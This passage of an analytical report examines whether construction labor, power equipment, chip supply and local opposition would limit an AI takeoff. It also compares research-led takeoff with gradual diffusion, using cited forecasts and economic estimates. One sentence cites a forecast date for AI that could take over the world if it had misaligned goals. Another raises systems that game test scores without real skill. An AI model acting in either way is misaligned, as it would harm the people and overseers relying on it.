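*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each gigawatt of data center capacity takes 5,000 person-years to build, including about 900 by electricians. The other workers include welders, equipment operators, laborers and the pipefitters who install the liquid cooling. Building a gigawatt of power plants takes another 6,000 person-years.

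The Abilene site suggests that the estimate for data centers is too low. Its total power, including cooling, is about 1.2 gigawatts, so by that estimate it should have needed about 1,100 person-years of electricians' work. Rosendin's 1,800 workers could have done that work in just over seven months, but the project took 29. Not all of them were electricians, and there were fewer of them at other times, but the true requirement could easily be twice the estimate.

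Electricians and pipefitters usually train for four to five years, so someone who starts when an AI takeoff begins may not qualify until after it ends. Instructors are also scarce. CSIS reports that they often earn $50,000 to $70,000 a year, while electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000.

Near Abilene, data centers have bid up wages. A local builder told The Texas Tribune that the data center site paid electricians twice what his subcontractors could. According to Voltgrid News, an electrician told CNBC in November 2026 that data centers paid at least three times what he could, and that one local company had lost 42 workers in a day. These accounts come from employers who lost staff, so they may not be typical.

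Associated Builders and Contractors, an industry group, estimates that US construction needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, but these figures cover all construction, and most of the hiring in 2026 is to replace retirees. The group also has an interest in the subject because it works with Meta on a $115 million training program for data center workers. Fortune (2026) cites projections that AI will require more than 300,000 new electricians over a decade in which about 200,000 will retire. CSIS expects AI construction to need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030, depending on how long the boom lasts.

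The workforce has grown faster than such warnings might suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs estimates construction jobs exposed to data centers have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, compared with 212,000 in June. Because the estimate compares data centers with other construction, an electrician who leaves homebuilding for a data center can raise it without adding to the number of electricians.

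Nationally, current plans for AI data centers would require between 1% and 3% of electricians. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, up from about 5 when it was published. Adding 25 gigawatts over two years would take about 11,000 of the country's roughly 800,000 electricians at CSIS's rate, or 22,000 at twice that rate.

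The labor shortage is much worse locally. Meta expects 5,000 construction jobs at its site in rural Louisiana, where the local branch of the electricians' union has 500 members, according to IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*. Most of the workers will have to come from elsewhere, as they did at Abilene.

### Turbines, transformers and chip factories

Higher wages can bring in electricians within weeks, but some equipment takes years to arrive no matter how much the buyer pays. The most efficient gas power plants use combined-cycle turbines, which capture waste heat to generate more electricity. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for these turbines. The three largest manufacturers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they have said they don't plan to expand production much.

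Crusoe avoided this wait by buying smaller turbines derived from jet engines. Cleanview dates the first order to December 2024 and the finished 360-megawatt plant to January 2026. Other developers did the same, and waits for these turbines grew too. One developer then ordered more than 670 piston engines for a single site, and others turned to fuel cells and ship engines. These substitutes make a seven-year wait less of an obstacle, but they cost more. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers, including their gas plants but not chips, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, about twice the usual price of a building without its own power.

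A site also needs transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity it receives. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years in 2025. A developer who orders one only after finding a site may finish the building before it can be connected to power.

Chip factories take even longer to add to the supply of computing. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In Taiwan, a new factory takes it around two years. A chipmaker can make more AI chips sooner by switching existing production lines from phone chips, but it has a limited number of lines to switch.

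### Local votes against data centers

In November 2026, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centers, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so these places may not be typical of American towns. A developer that loses one vote can also look for another town.

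State decisions could matter more. Texas has some of the country's largest data center projects, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a statewide moratorium on data centers. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a pipeline that was to supply gas to a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate site. Companies that build their own power plants avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they also need pipelines and air pollution permits, which give opponents more decisions to challenge.

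### What would arrive before a takeoff ended

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster for one year, and a new data center takes two years from order to operation. Any data center that companies order during that year will open after the speedup has ended.

They still receive what they ordered earlier. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 2.3-fold during a one-year takeoff, compared with more than 4,000-fold (2.3¹⁰) over ten ordinary years. The takeoff would therefore have to produce ten years' worth of progress with a tiny fraction of the usual new computing capacity.

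If the same progress instead takes five years, the stock grows 2.3⁵-fold, or about 64-fold. Everything that arrives in the first two years was ordered before the takeoff, and it brings the stock to 2.3², or about 5.3, times its starting level. Orders placed in the first three years of the takeoff add another 59 times the starting level, which is 92% of the final stock.

The result depends heavily on how long a site takes:

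| Time from order to operation | Share of the final stock ordered during a one-year takeoff | During a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Colossus 1) | 43% | 98% |
| 16 months (first building at Abilene) | 0% | 95% |
| 2 years | 0% | 92% |
| 4 years (JLL's average wait for power) | 0% | 57% |
| 7 years (longest wait for turbines) | 0% | 0% |

These shares assume that the stock keeps growing at its usual rate. If companies doubled every order from the first day and sites took two years to build, they would have no extra computing after one year but nearly twice as much after five. Chipmakers and turbine manufacturers would have to double their output to fill those orders, and that would probably take much of the five years.

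Construction delays can keep newly ordered chips from contributing to an AI takeoff that lasts one year, but not one that lasts five. Whether a one-year takeoff could happen without those chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments and how many existing chips a company could use for research.

### Using chips that already exist

Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. One project could in principle use 40 times as many chips without anyone building a data center, but those chips belong to many companies, are spread over many sites, and most are already in use. This 40-fold margin is also shrinking, because the computing used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year while installed capacity grows 2.3-fold.

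A company could more easily move its own chips from serving customers to research. Suppose it uses a quarter of its chips for research and half to serve paying customers. Moving that half to research would triple its computing for research within days, an increase that would normally take 16 months. The company would lose most of its revenue, which it may need to pay for its next data centers. Investors might accept that for a few months if they could see research speeding up, but the company could make this move only once.

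This is the best reply to the second half of premise 5, because it doesn't depend on electricians. It doesn't defeat the premise, since research computing would grow far more than threefold over ten ordinary years of research. But anyone who relies on construction times to rule out a short takeoff also has to show that a few times today's research computing would not be enough to produce one.

### Building faster

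AI could shorten some of the work on new sites by comparing locations, drawing up plans, preparing permit applications and finding mistakes before crews start. Rosendin's team needed months to produce a design that Crusoe could offer to tenants, and an AI might do it in days. But crews at Abilene began clearing land long before the whole campus had a final plan, so the project would speed up by less than the design time saved, and turbines would not arrive any sooner.

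AI could also guide less experienced workers through an earpiece. Licensing rules reserve work on live circuits for fully trained electricians, because a mistake can kill someone or destroy millions of dollars' worth of chips. But workers do much of the wiring at a new site before the power is on, so one electrician might supervise more novices than today. The novices would still need practice at bending conduit and joining thick cables.

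Prefabrication already saves a lot of labor on site. Rosendin's subsidiary made 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure in a factory, and crews then connected the finished units. But someone still has to build and equip the factory, and prefabrication doesn't shorten the wait for power.

Building abroad would help only if the other country had enough electricity. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation, but around 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's, according to Epoch AI. China could supply it most easily, but American companies are unlikely to put their best chips there. President Trump has also pledged a "tremendous tax" on US data centers built abroad.

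Very high returns would draw in workers, because wages are a small part of what a data center costs. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At $100,000 a year each, CSIS's 5,000 person-years of labor would cost $500 million. If a site needed twice as much labor and paid triple the wages, labor would cost $3 billion, or about 7% of Epoch's total. Delay is more expensive, because if chips stay useful for five years, leaving a gigawatt of them idle wastes about $500 million a month, as much as the entire original wage bill. A developer with chips waiting therefore has a strong incentive to outbid homebuilders for electricians.

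At first, higher pay mostly draws electricians away from other work. A tenfold increase in the current building program would need between 14% and 28% of all US electricians, which would mean postponing many homes, schools and repairs. Governments have directed that much labor in wartime. In the Second World War, American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to about 42, largely by dividing the work into simple steps that people who had never built a ship could do. That improvement took about two years, so a similar effort could greatly change a five-year AI takeoff but would come too late for one that lasted a year.

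### Which limit binds first

In the United States today, the tightest limit is power. Lovely cites an industry report that identifies power delivery, not construction, as the bottleneck, and 56% of the experts in Turner & Townsend's survey called power a major obstacle. Companies' actions are better evidence than survey answers. OpenAI's partners are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation at great expense, which would make little sense if utilities could connect them in time. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's problem was a shortage of buildings with power for its chips, not a shortage of chips.

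The construction labor shortage makes building more expensive and probably causes some delays. Turner & Townsend found that data center construction costs rose 13% in a year, though labor is only one possible reason. But Voltgrid News points out that CNBC's report on the shortage did not identify any project that the shortage had delayed by a specific number of months. If developers solved the power problem, chips would become the main limit, because developers could then plug in every chip TSMC made and would have to wait for more factories.

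Local consent is the hardest limit to forecast. It has changed the plans for only some sites so far, and it does not affect chips already running. But a statewide moratorium in Texas could quickly make it a tighter limit than power. Companies have shown they can buy their own generators and triple an electrician's pay, but they have had much less success in public votes.

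## Research-led takeoff compared with gradual diffusion

A moratorium in Texas would delay new chips but leave AI companies with the ones already running, and forecasters disagree about how those chips could affect the economy. Some expect AI research to speed up first and then produce capable robots. Others expect AI to take over ordinary jobs first, with the extra output funding faster growth. Still others expect change to stay slow however capable AI becomes. A less familiar view is that AI research changes gradually and most other jobs then change abruptly. In any of these scenarios, AI could prove theorems years before it can repair a pipe.

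### Research first, then robots

In AI 2027, AI masters research reasoning early, and this starts the takeoff. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the resulting superintelligence automates most of the economy by about 2029. The research requires some agency and common sense but no dexterity, because superintelligent AI solves robotics afterwards. Erdil also predicted that AI would automate the reasoning in AI research early, which is the first step of this path, but he considers the path unlikely.

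Forethought calls the later stage an **industrial explosion**, in which physical production grows by making more of its own workers and machines. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom.

How much AI could add by directing people depends on how much better the best workers are than the average one. David Manheim objected that *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, assumes worker output follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 20% of average output, someone better than 99% of colleagues produces only about 1.5 times the average. If the best workers are many times better than average, bringing everyone up to their level would add far more. But in manual trades, part of their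 advantage comes from physical practice, which spoken instructions from an AI can't replace.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast robots could build more robots. The estimate uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, adding robots and chips as goods the economy makes for itself. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because nobody would be available to staff extra factories. A fully automated economy could put its output into more factories and robots, and would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. This growth requires no new technology or self-improving AI.

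The first years would be slower, because so few robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Growth would continue even if a few tasks still needed people. If one task in 20 did, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

Binder's estimate assumes that AI learns to control robots when it learns to do all remote work. Binder argues that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure with laundry doesn't refute this, since Astra can't do every remote job either. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and is operated by a cable. This is a good reply to the claim that robots need humanlike hands, although an amputee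 feels some of the force through the cable and often has another hand to help.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Suppose the world has 100,000 capable robots. Reaching a billion would require 10,000 times as many, or about 13 doublings (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). At one doubling a year, that would take about 13 years.

| Doubling time | Years to 100 million robots | Years to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
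| 6 months | 5 | 7 |
| 1 year | 10 | 13 |
| 20 months | 17 | 22 |
| 3 years | 30 | 40 |

If the number of robots doubles every year, there are 800,000 after three years, too few to notice in employment figures. After ten years there are about 100 million. If each does one person's work, they equal only 3% of the world's 3.5 billion workers, but a little over three years later they equal more than a quarter. An industrial explosion could therefore look like gradual diffusion for a decade.

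The early doublings could come faster, because people in existing factories would build the robots. Manufacturers shipped over five times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, which is more than two doublings. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Going from 100,000 to 50 million in five years would require the number to double about every seven months. Later doublings also need more mines and power plants.

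Even if AI research took off within a year, people would probably keep doing most physical work for years afterwards, unless the AI found a much faster way to manufacture. A research-led takeoff could therefore happen while the plumbing trade changes gradually.

### Ordinary jobs first, then faster growth

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they describe a cycle in which each generation of AI can do more tasks, firms use it for those tasks, and the economy grows and invests the proceeds in chips, factories and other capital. AI acquires the late skills during this cycle, mainly because developers keep adding computing power. Economic growth could eventually be ten times faster than today, but only after waves of job losses that everyone notices.

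One argument against a research-led takeoff is that research and development (R&D) contributes little to economic growth. US labor productivity has grown about 1.9% a year since 1988. By one estimate, private R&D accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of this and public R&D for another 0.2, together about 20% of the growth. Giving workers more machines and buildings contributed about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so automating all labor should be worth far more than automating research.

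This is good evidence about where most of the value lies, but not about which work AI will automate first. An AI company might automate its own researchers before accountants, even if accounting is worth more in total, because faster research helps it beat its rivals. The 20% figure also reflects what human researchers achieved, and some of the growth that economists credit to new machines depended on somebody inventing them.

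Erdil and Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI researchers do neither, so the list is better evidence about medical research than about AI research.

Events in 2026 fit poorly with the prediction that large job losses would come before AI sped up research. The speedup METR measured at Anthropic came before any large wave of job losses, though it fell far short of explosive progress.

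### Slow change whatever AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare knowledge work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to make, carrying out the plan, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and answering for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but somebody still has to work out what users need and take responsibility when the software fails. As AI takes over easy decisions, people move on to harder ones. Software engineers would end up supervising AI, much as crane operators supervise a machine that does the lifting.

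Legal rules could keep diffusion gradual even if AI mastered the skills it may automate last. For example, the law could still require an engineer to sign off on a bridge even if AI had perfect agency. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to keep such rules, so their forecast of gradual diffusion is partly a recommendation.

*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their view, describes another source of delay. People can learn some of what improves a normal technology only by using it, so progress has to wait for products and customers. This delays AI research less, because the company that builds the AI is also its first customer.

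Narayanan and Kapoor also cite evidence that AI has caused few layoffs. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But they point out that AI would probably reduce hiring before it caused layoffs. A Federal Reserve study they cite found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

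Binder replies that slow adoption can only delay an industrial explosion, and that a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also thinks AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains. But a firm can't yet hold an AI responsible for mistakes, as it can a new employee.

### One job first, then the rest

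Another view is that AI companies' priorities matter more than the difficulty of each skill. Daniel Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. The companies work on it constantly, so they soon use any easy improvement and progress is fairly steady. Other jobs get much less attention until AI has largely taken over AI research. The companies then turn their much better systems to those jobs, so a teacher or novelist sees a more sudden change than an AI researcher does. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models do these other jobs much worse than they could.

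If Paleka is right, some skills are automated late because few people have worked on automating them, and evolution has little to do with it. This is plausible for office work but not for grasping, which roboticists have studied since the 1960s. Physical jobs also can't change as abruptly as remote ones, because companies have to build the robots first.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) agrees that the industry has narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research, but questions whether AI that is superhuman at everything would soon follow. A company might instead end up with a system that is excellent at raising test scores but mediocre at teaching children.

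Researchers also disagree about how suddenly AI gains abilities. METR found evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes this. In METR's software data, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% takes about ten doublings of the time horizon, or three and a half years at the pace since 2023, which is fast but would give teachers some warning.

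### How much depends on each premise

The premise that AI masters abstract reasoning first rules out hardly any of these paths. Much more depends on the other four:

| Suppose that | Then |
|---|---|
| All five premises hold | AI spreads through ordinary jobs first, and growth rises gradually |
| AI research needs neither the late skills nor many new chips | Research speeds up first and may then supply the late skills |
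| Most remote jobs don't need the late skills | AI takes over remote work while robots are still clumsy |
| The late skills arrive quickly | Remote jobs change within a few years, and physical jobs as fast as companies can build robots |
| Tasks left to people hardly limit output | Cheap reasoning alone makes the economy grow very fast |
| AI masters all the skills at about the same time | Robots can start building robots without a research-led takeoff |

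Slow adoption could delay any of these changes except a speedup inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their systems. If a premise is only partly true, the result would combine research-led takeoff and gradual diffusion. For example, agents that could do half of AI research, but lacked the skills AI may automate last, would speed up research by a limited amount while other jobs changed gradually. The evidence from 2026 seems to fit this mixed outcome best.

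### Missing skills or slow adoption

AI's effects outside AI companies are still modest. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centers had added about 0.3% to US GDP.

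In March 2026, Anthropic compared what language models could do with what people used Claude for. In computer and mathematical jobs, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's use at work covered only 33%. Part of this gap comes from how Anthropic measured it. The 94% is based on 2023 ratings of whether AI could halve the time a task takes. The 33% gives full weight to tasks Claude does by itself and half weight to tasks where it assists someone. If people used Claude as an assistant for every feasible task, coverage would be about 47%.

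Slow adoption probably explains why three-quarters of businesses don't use AI at all, since many of them must have work it could help with, such as writing letters or checking invoices. It may also explain an example from Anthropic, which has not seen Claude authorize drug refills even though the task is rated fully feasible. Legal rules, special software and the need for a person to check the result could all be obstacles.

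The software figures measure the effect on developers who already use AI, so slow adoption can't explain them as easily. By Amdahl's law, if writing code were 23% of the work and AI made it instant, releases would rise by 30%. Studies cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. The result is about what one would expect if AI wrote the code and people still did everything else. Some of the remaining work takes common sense and agency, and some stays with people because they have the authority to approve a release.

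AI companies are a better test because their researchers have the best models and strong reasons to use them. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, so missing skills limit AI even where adoption is fast. But METR's results at Anthropic suggest that many other firms could get more out of today's models than they currently do. AI may, however, be better suited to AI research than to most other work.

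The profit and GDP figures do little to distinguish the two explanations. Profits can stay flat even when AI works well, if competition makes firms pass the savings on to customers. Furman's 0.3% measures data center construction, which would raise GDP in the short run even if nobody used the chips inside.

### Forecasts and what changed them

The two camps' forecasts overlap more than their arguments do. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by Toby Ord, gives Kokotajlo's median as 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of such AI by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050, which includes Erdil's date.

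From 2023 until Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier. During 2026, Kokotajlo's moved earlier again, which the AI Futures Project attributes partly to METR's newer version of its time horizons. The project's mid-2026 update added two more ways of estimating when an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up their programmers. Both gave dates close to the one from time horizons.

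For the programming method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would be enough to replace them. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so programmers would be replaceable in the first half of 2028. If AI now makes programmers only 20% faster, the top of the range METR found in an experiment, it would take 33 months. The growth rate matters more, because if the gain doubles every ten months instead of five, the original 21 months becomes 42.

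Kokotajlo's five-month figure relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. As another check, the AI Futures Project compared real events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that they were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, AI would reach the same milestone in mid-2027. All these dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

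Economists expect little of this to show up in GDP soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The working paper of the same name reports that the median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, slightly above the usual projections of 2.0%. Yet the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the historical lag between a new technology and its economic effects among the reasons for the modest growth forecasts. The survey ended in February 2026, before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture and METR measured the speedup at Anthropic, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

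Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans in August. The typical answers implied that GDP would be 10% higher in 2030 than without AI, or about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year over four years. About a tenth of respondents had views in line with Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15% a year. That scenario would probably require both a research-led takeoff, in which AI improves itself, and fast diffusion.

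According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think it could become clear in the next year or two which scenario is under way. But GDP would be a late sign of a research-led takeoff, because AI could improve greatly inside a few companies before other firms changed how they work.
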